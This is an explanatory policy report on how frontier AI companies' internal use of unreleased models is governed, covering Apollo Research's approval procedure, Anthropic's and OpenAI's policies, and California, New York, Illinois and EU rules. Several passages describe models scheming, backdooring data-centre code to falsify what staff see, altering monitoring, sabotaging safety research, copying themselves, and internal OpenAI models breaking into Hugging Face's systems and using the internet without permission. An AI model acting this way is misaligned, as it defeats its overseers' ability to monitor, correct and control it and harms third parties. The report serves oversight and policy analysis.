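# Governing AI Companies' Internal Use of Their Most Advanced Models

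## What internal deployment is and why it causes concern

Internal deployment, also called internal use, means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment, or release, means making it available to customers or the public. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Their staff usually work with a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside can. Part of that work is AI R&D automation, which means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Most AI regulation focuses on release. Governing internal deployment means starting earlier, with the company's decision to begin using a model, and also covering what the company tells governments and the public and what outsiders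 can check.

The definition comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording and distinguishes internal deployment from development, with deployment beginning once a tool does useful work inside the company.

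A definition that covers only models available inside a company leaves out cases where the company uses a model it already sells to work on its own training code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore counts every model that does privileged tasks inside a developer, released or not. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, use a narrower definition that covers unreleased models and any in-house versions of released models that have greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters than the public versions.

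### How it differs from release

Apollo distinguishes internal deployment from public release by three features. The first is the system itself. A public model normally refuses harmful requests and runs behind content filters. Inside the company, researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that companies accept this because they control the environment and know their users, and because the model performs better without the restraints. An internal model may also have permissions that customers' chatbots don't, such as reading the company's private code, changing it, or starting training runs. Apollo acknowledged in its April 2025 report that its account of these permissions was largely guesswork.

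The second feature is privileged access. A company may give the model to all staff and contractors, to a few teams, or only to its leadership. Limiting access means fewer people could misuse the model, but also that fewer would notice if someone did. Insiders may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. An employee could then tell the model to put that employee's interests first.

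Apollo uses the term "privileged application" for what insiders do with the model. This ranges from having it answer a researcher's questions to having it do the work of entire teams, and Apollo worries most about its use for AI R&D. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies (METR, 2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to company figures cited by the newsletter writer Liberty (2026) in *Living One Model Ahead*.

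### The delay before release

The usual historical example is GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues think this period has since become shorter, citing three weeks for GPT-5. That figure is a minimum because it counts only the time METR had access before the launch. OpenAI's own staff may have had the model much longer.

The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are firmer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities, test results and safeguards, staff received an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic first released a model of this class to the public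 on 9 June, fifteen weeks after internal use began. It describes that model, Claude Fable 5, as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Axios reported the release the same day in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Companies have a commercial reason to prolong such periods. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote on social media that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that OpenAI had brought some of its plans forward by six months. One post is weak evidence, but it fits Apollo's prediction that companies would come to see releasing a model as helping their rivals.

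Some models may never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that staff at both companies have this fear about models now in-house. Apollo also points to Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence and so will probably keep every model it builds before then in-house. A rule that takes effect at release would not cover models that are never released.

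How much a delay in release matters depends on how fast the company's research moves in the meantime. Suppose a company gives a new model to its researchers on 1 January and releases it on 1 July. If the model makes no difference to their work, the company's research in July is six months ahead of what its customers have just received. If the model doubles the speed of research, the company is ahead by what would previously have taken twelve months.

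Stix and colleagues arrive at the same doubling with a rough calculation. They start with an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the training computation. They then suppose that an AI researcher raises this yearly factor from 3 to 9. At the new pace, efficiency triples in six months, because the square root of 9 is 3, so a year's progress takes half as long. Apollo describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but tripling the yearly factor only doubles the rate. Tripling the rate would raise the yearly factor to 27 and fit a year's progress into four months.

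In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach the company's threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

### The case against waiting for release

In *What AI companies should do*, a list of recommendations on the AI Lab Watch blog, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) urged companies to prepare for the risk that their models will scheme and escape during internal deployment. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Escape, as the post uses the term, includes both leaving the data centre and gaining root access to it, which is full administrative control of its computers. In one scenario from the post, a capable model inserts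 a backdoor into the data centre's code and then intercepts what the staff type and see. The staff keep improving the model for a month without knowing that some of what they see is false, and by then it is strong enough to act openly.

In a footnote, Stein-Perlman goes further and suggests that much of the danger from AI may come "from the lab using AIs internally to do AI development". The footnote quotes these words without naming their source, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was making a narrower claim. Shlegeris was discussing the risk of scheming by early models, just powerful enough to be both very useful and dangerous, at companies that make a reasonable effort to prevent catastrophe. Shlegeris held that most of that risk comes from AI development, because models doing this work need computing power and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a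 model) and could use them to run AIs that nobody monitors.

For accountability, Stein-Perlman's post also recommends that a company bring in external auditors by the time AI can triple the rate of R&D. The company should show them its risk assessments and deployment plans, give them more information on request, and have them publish summaries with an overall estimate of the risk. Stein-Perlman thought most of the post's recommendations were worth adopting even for a company acting alone, but was unsure about external auditing, whose benefit "may be small if done unilaterally".

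Three months later, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) criticized the timing of safety tests. Many companies have frontier safety policies, published rules for which model capabilities trigger which precautions, and many of these policies centred on testing a model before its release. METR argued that pre-release testing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but that a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers. All of these could happen before a test done just ahead of release.

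Of these risks, theft is the hardest to undo. A company can end internal misuse by switching the model off, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. METR wanted companies to keep testing before release, but also to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast those capabilities before training. Practice has moved slowly in that direction. In February 2026, Anthropic held its first alignment review before widespread internal use of a model, allowing 24 hours to review Mythos Preview. The argument has also spread beyond AI safety specialists. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, calls for safeguards on risky uses behind closed doors as well as on public releases.

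### Apollo's two paths to harm

METR lists dangers, while Apollo tries to show how they could unfold and also proposes a procedure for approving internal use. One of Apollo's scenarios ends in loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It starts with a model whose goals differ from those its developers intended, either because training rewarded the wrong thing or because good behaviour in training does not carry over to real use. The model hides this difference because its developers would step in if they noticed it. Stix and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models showed parts of this behaviour, though the models schemed incompetently and in controlled settings.

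Next, the company uses the model to help develop its successors. The model performs well (in Apollo's example, it cuts the cost of training to a third), so the developers give it bigger projects and more freedom. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, which it found so reliable that it came to use the model with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier ones. But Anthropic also judged it the best-aligned model it had trained, so the case supports only the step from good performance to greater trust.

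Everything after that is conjecture. In Apollo's scenario, the model encounters ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. It learns that gathering resources, evading oversight and protecting its goal all help it finish its work, and each success reinforces this behavior. It then hides copies of itself, alters the monitoring software, sabotages safety research that might expose it, and gains influence over later models. By the time staff find out, millions of copies may be running across the company and its partners. The scenario relies on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which holds that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Fast research makes the scenario somewhat more plausible, because a company that replaces each model as soon as a better one is ready has little time to examine any of them.

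On Apollo's other path, the model may be perfectly obedient. A company uses AI to improve AI, each better model speeds up the next round, and capabilities rise rapidly in what Apollo calls an internal intelligence explosion. If the gains come from software alone, the company needs no conspicuous new data centres, so outsiders who track chips and electricity notice nothing. The company now has a workforce that never rests and can be copied at will, which lets it outcompete human firms in almost any market. It may also gain powers of cyberattack and intelligence analysis that used to belong to states. Governments might gradually come to depend on it, or a few insiders might deliberately seize power. Apollo imagines an executive and some trusted researchers with unrestricted use of the newest model, who could use it to manipulate the population or hack automated military systems.

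Companies have begun to use AI to improve AI, but the intelligence explosion, the economic dominance and the coup are all conjecture. Much depends on the assumption that software improvements alone can drive rapid progress. Experiments also need computing power, and if that is the bottleneck, progress will be slower and will show in purchases of chips and electricity. Some internal progress is already visible, since OpenAI has published figures on its research agents, though it chose which figures to publish.

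### Few, skilled and trusted users

Internal use of a model seems safer than public release, because a company's staff are few, skilled and known to their employer, while the users of a released model are anonymous and some are criminals.

Keeping a model internal does reduce the risk that strangers will misuse it. Axios reported that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos, but that Anthropic added safeguards for the public that send certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Delaney and colleagues also acknowledge that an internal model is probably no easier for outsiders to steal than a released one, and perhaps harder.

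But a model can misbehave without a malicious user. Scientific American reported that in 2026, models in an internal OpenAI test, one of them unreleased, broke into an outside company's systems. Anthropic's system card also describes problematic actions by early internal versions of Mythos Preview. The harm in such cases depends on what the model can access, which is usually more when it is used inside the company than outside. Skilled staff help only while they have time to check the model's work, and Stix and colleagues expect models to write code faster than people can review it.

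A company can trust its internal users only so far. Where the whole company has access, users can include contractors and people with no expertise in safety. A single dishonest employee with a helpful-only model has a tool that no customer can get, and a foreign government could recruit such an employee to obtain the model. Delaney and colleagues therefore treat insiders as a threat separate from the models. Stix and colleagues also expect AI systems to increasingly use internal models, possibly becoming their only users, and a company cannot vet AI systems the way it vets its staff.

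## How a company decides whether and how to use its own new model

When a company finishes training a model, its researchers usually want to start using it at once. Stix and colleagues at Apollo found almost no rules about what should happen first, so they proposed requiring the company to test the model and get a dedicated board's approval to use it.

### Apollo's procedure

The company tests the model before anyone there uses it. Apollo wants these tests to look for scheming in particular, and to check whether the company's controls would still work if the model did scheme. Later tests are less reliable because a scheming model with access to the company's code could already have interfered with them.

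Staff then compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must take further precautions. The company sets these thresholds in advance so that it isn't deciding what counts as dangerous when it already has a model it wants to use.

An Internal Deployment Team reports the findings to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which approves or refuses the use. If the board approves, it also decides who may use the model and for what. For example, it might let a few dozen engineers write code with the model but forbid the model to start training runs. After approval, the company must keep monitoring the model and have people review what it does.

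Three documents support these steps. The frontier safety policy sets the tests, thresholds and precautions. Most large developers already have one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what they share, including a timetable for tests and conditions for halting development. Apollo wants companies to extend these policies explicitly to internal use. The internal usage policy gives staff different levels of access depending on what their work requires and, possibly, their security clearance. The oversight framework sets up the team and the board and gives them the power to enforce the other two.

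Apollo compares the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but the next layer may stop a danger that slips through. This works only if the holes are in different places. If a model can deceive the testers, and the board relies only on the testers' results, the board adds little protection.

### What Apollo took from other industries

Apollo reviewed US rules for several dangerous kinds of research, including work on nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft and new drugs. It focused most on pathogens and toxins, new chemicals, and new pesticides, because their harms, like those of AI, can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly.

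A US laboratory that wants to keep a listed pathogen, such as the anthrax bacterium, must register with the federal government, and everyone with access to it needs an FBI security check. A company that wants to manufacture a new chemical must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days ahead so the agency can assess the risk. The agency also generally requires a permit to field-test an unregistered pesticide on more than ten acres.

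Stix and colleagues found three themes in such rules: assessing and reducing risk under some form of oversight, sharing safety-critical information with selected parties, and limiting access within the organisation. Their procedure includes all three. Its access tiers resemble the checks on laboratory staff. Apollo also wants companies to write a system card before internal use and share it with cleared staff and government agencies, much as chemical makers give notice before production.

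The pesticide rule also suggests a distinction between internal uses of a new model. Having a few researchers examine the model in isolation is something like a laboratory study, while having thousands of copies write the company's code is closer to a field trial, even though both happen inside one company.

The comparison is weakest on who decides. A federal agency can refuse a pesticide permit, but the board Apollo proposes would be part of the company that wants to use the model. Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies to keep the report's scope narrow, and they say they are not judging where intervention would work best.

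### The rules at the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules that cover some internal models, but at both companies the final decision normally lies with executives.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) relies on Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. A report must cover an internal model if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using a model that meets the test, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

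Those 30 days start at the determination, and staff may already have been using the model for some time. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must also review how it decided to use the model and whether the decision still seems reasonable. Anthropic is therefore accountable for its decisions, but mostly after it has made them. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves "relevant" deployment decisions, but the policy sets no test that a model must pass before staff first use it. The 24-hour review before wide use of Mythos Preview went further than the policy requires.

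The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Astra became the first model at the Critical level on 1 September 2026, because of its hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

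An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, but it still relies mainly on the older framework for the most serious risks. The table also includes requirements that OpenAI announced in August 2026 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

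| | Apollo's proposal (April 2025) | Anthropic (policy of 8 July 2026) | OpenAI (framework of April 2025, requirements of 26 August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, for highly advanced models | Yes, if a model's risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Yes, through safeguards during development at the Critical level and monitoring of the strongest models |
| What triggers an assessment? | A plan to use the model internally | The regular Risk Report, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Signs that a model may reach a High or Critical threshold |
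| Who decides? | The Internal Deployment Overseeing Board | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| What does the company publish? | A system card for cleared staff and government agencies, not necessarily for the public | Risk Reports, with some redactions | A technical report on the July 2026 incident, and early guidelines for safety documentation |

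In a policy published in September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI R&D. Meta's policy of February 2025 centred on release. If a model reached the "high" risk level, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team, so keeping the model in-house was part of the safeguard.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

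Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February, ended that promise. Staff received an early version of Mythos Preview the same day, so the weaker commitments applied throughout that model's internal use.

Anthropic justified the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argued that if one company pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. In April Anthropic added a clarification that it can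 still pause whenever it sees fit.

According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. The freedom to pause does not answer this criticism, since any company has it. The old promise mattered because it bound Anthropic before the company could know what it would lose by pausing.

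The new policy still has a threshold for AI R&D automation, which Anthropic can reach in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration in progress, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must point to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

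In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this definition. The company does not count the threshold as met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays level.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

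Several duties go with the threshold:

- Anthropic must complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It must log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models.
- It must assess its models' alignment systematically, and its own testers must become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programme.
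- It must report on all of this in its Risk Reports.

An outside review is required only when a Risk Report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. On a literal reading, the November finding does not trigger this requirement, because it is based on expected models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees help choose Anthropic's directors, can still request a review at any time.

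The threshold also does not automatically oblige Anthropic to pause. Anthropic must delay development, if necessary, in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model beyond the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It must then match their precautions. Neither duty applies in a close race where some competitors are careless.

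Anthropic recommends stricter rules for all developers at this level, including internal controls that even a chief executive could not easily bypass. These recommendations are close to Apollo's internal usage policy, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt the stricter rules on its own.

### OpenAI tightens its rules after July 2026

OpenAI changed its rules after models in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not applied its public models' safeguards to all internal tests.

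OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or in a test. For Astra-class models, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with hindsight.

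An alert is useful only if someone has to act on it. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed models using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how serious this was. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a training run and who can approve a restart.

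The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened security. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August and could not go ahead until smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment.

In September, OpenAI proposed an earlier checkpoint than Apollo's. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

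By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with alignment tests and close monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that monitoring now covers all internal uses that involve tools. In August, the monitoring requirement for everyday work with tools applied only to Astra-class models.

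### Should the strongest models stay in-house?

Some people at the leading companies see internal deployment as the safer choice. Mills, reporting for Axios in November 2026, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said people disagreed over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under one proposal, the strongest models would stay inside the companies, and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Others want the companies to stop training new models.

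Withholding a model from customers keeps it from criminals and gives defenders time to prepare. But Mills's sources also said the newest models were hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and withholding them from customers does not make them easier to contain.

An Anthropic spokesperson gave Mills a similar answer, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins with training and includes its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

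Mills's sources are mostly anonymous, so the article is better evidence of a dispute than of what the models can do. Still, the July incident supports the spokesperson's point, since the model mainly responsible had never been released. A company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous has more reason to require approval for using it internally. Reserving the best models for their makers would also widen the makers' advantage over everyone else, which raises the concern about power in Apollo's second path to harm.

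### Boards that executives can overrule

Apollo concedes that a company could overrule or disband its oversight board. The existing arrangements have the same weakness. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company can also rewrite the rules its oversight bodies enforce, as Anthropic did in February with its directors' approval.

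Internal rules can make this harder to do quietly. Anthropic must show its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and staff can report violations anonymously to more than one person. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger its competitors already pose, the directors and the Trust must both approve the report.

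None of these rules would stop determined executives, but they make it more likely that directors, staff or the public would find out. Apollo's board would be most useful in the same way, by recording refusals that executives would have to override openly.

### The cost of waiting

The opposite worry is that requiring approval slows careful companies while careless ones move ahead. Anthropic relied on this argument when it gave up its promise to pause, and competition has since given it more reason to make it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company believes it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The more a model speeds up research, the more progress a company loses with each week of delay.

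That is a strong argument against an open-ended pause by one company but a weak one against a short review. Anthropic's alignment review of Mythos Preview took only a day. Skipping precautions can cause much longer delays, as OpenAI found when it had to halt training and move staff to security work after the July incident.

A review can take longer, and a board that is only allowed to approve quickly is a weak safeguard. If the tests reveal a serious problem, the company may face the long delay that Anthropic fears. Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough, so that competitors face the same delay.

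## What companies must report about internal use

California, New York and Illinois, the first three US states to pass comprehensive laws on frontier AI, require companies to report, mostly in confidence, on the risks of using a new model internally. They don't require anyone outside the company to approve that use. The European Union also requires reports, but it is unclear whether its rules apply to a model used only inside the company.

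### California's SB 53

The first of the state laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It covers any developer that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The duties on internal use apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer can meet both tests without releasing the model. Safe Superintelligence would probably be exempt from these duties however capable its models became, because it does not sell anything yet.

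A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the security of unreleased model weights. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

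SB 53 lets each company set its own procedures. It goes further than a voluntary policy because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A company can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every three months, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. Developers submit the summaries through a secure portal linked from the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

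Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of an unreleased model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If an internal model breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and nobody is hurt, the developer must report it only if the harm reaches the catastrophic level or the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

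SB 53 gives the state no power to approve, delay or forbid internal use. It also doesn't entitle the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a model or see the full assessment behind a summary. The office must review incident reports, but the law doesn't specify what it should do with the summaries. The state might learn more from employees. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can take serious concerns to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously inside the company.

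### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's provisions on internal use but gives the state more control over reporting. A company needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send its summaries less often than every three months. That office can also write new rules and consider further reporting requirements. A large developer must file a statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York, but it does not have to list its models. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

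Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, which can read unredacted documents and must check whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its requirements on internal use. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

All three laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so they cover models that a company never releases. They also cover a company's internal use of models it already sells. The duties begin at different times:

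| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of the company | Not required | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published framework covering internal use | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, on a plain reading |
| Incident reports | January 2026, within 15 days | 1 January 2027, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027, within 72 hours |
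| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois requirement for summaries seems to apply from 1 January 2027, a year before a company must publish the framework that governs its assessments. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives that as the date the law takes effect, with some duties following a year later. The clause on summaries has no later date of its own.

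### Laws that don't mention internal use

When a law doesn't mention internal use, whether it covers that use depends largely on what "deploy" means. Stix and colleagues at Apollo reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that the word can often be read to include use inside the company. That reading works only if the text doesn't define the word more narrowly. The three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so they cover internal use only because other clauses mention it.

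The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025, shows how much the definition of deployment can matter. The bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, and would enforce those requests by banning non-compliant deployment. But it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company that kept its model in-house would face no enforcement.

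The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet them. But *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the Act's coverage of internal deployment as an open question.

The argument that the Act covers internal models starts with its rules on AI systems, meaning models plus the software and tools around them. These rules apply when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. However, under a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble), a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, because a company has to connect a model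 to tools and infrastructure before staff can do much with it.

However, the Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market or enters service. A company could claim these exemptions by describing its internal use as research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models is product work, but they acknowledge that these boundaries are untested.

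Even if the Act applies, regulators may learn little. Under the Code, companies must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, whether or not they release the model. But the detailed Model Report, which includes test results and describes how the company has used the model, is due only when the company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework. This expectation is in tension with the recital, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report would seem to be due as well.

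### An invented case

Suppose a large developer has engineers in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin. It finishes a model on 1 February 2027, assesses the risks, lets its staff use the model from 8 February, and releases it on 2 August. It sends its summaries to the states at the end of each quarter.

On 8 February, the company doesn't have to notify any of the three states. New York and Illinois have its registration, which doesn't mention the model. Its published framework describes how it makes such decisions but doesn't disclose this one.

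The first summaries arrive on 31 March, seven weeks after staff began using the model. They must cover the company's assessment, but none of the state laws requires them to name the model, give the date its use began or include test results. If the company had told California that it would report every six months, and that schedule was reasonable, California's summary would arrive at the end of June. The company would have needed New York and Illinois to agree to the same delay.

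On 10 May, staff discover that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring software in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The company must tell New York and Illinois by 13 May and California by 25 May. If the incident is serious enough under the EU's Code, the company must also report it in the EU within two to 15 days, depending on its severity. The public may first learn of it in January 2028, when California and New York are due to publish anonymised reports on the year's incidents.

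When the company releases the model on 2 August, 25 weeks after internal use began, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to disclose that its staff have been using the model since February. The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report around the time of release. If the broad reading of the recital is right, the office receives it in February instead, when the engineers in Dublin started working with the model. Illinois's first audit comes in 2028 at the earliest.

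If the company cancels the release, the three states still receive their quarterly summaries, but the public report never becomes due. Under the narrow reading of the EU Act, the Model Report never becomes due either.

### Why regulators learn so little

Although the company in this example follows the rules, regulators know little about its model for months. Kwon and Casper attribute this to three gaps in American and European rules, which they identified before New York and Illinois finalized their rules.

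One problem is unclear scope. Laws in California and New York call for companies to review the risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. A company could call its use a trial, and there may be no clear point when the trial becomes routine work.

The rules are also written for a finished product, but between February and March the company might train its model further on its own code and connect it to other AI systems. Each change could look minor even if together they made the model much more capable. The state laws let the company define which changes are substantial enough to require new public disclosures, and the EU's Code relies on the company to notice when its earlier safety case no longer holds.

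The third gap is that regulators depend on the company for nearly everything they know. Only staff are placed to notice problems with an internal model, while a released one is also watched by users, researchers and journalists. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a model's weights, but it would first have to know that the model existed. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

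One proposed remedy is to base legal duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on or tasks that involve sensitive infrastructure. This would target the risk well, but regulators would still need the company to tell them what the model does. A threshold for the total computing power spent running a model would be easier to check, but might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to address some of these problems. Illinois's audits should help with verification, though only once a year.

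### What a useful report would contain

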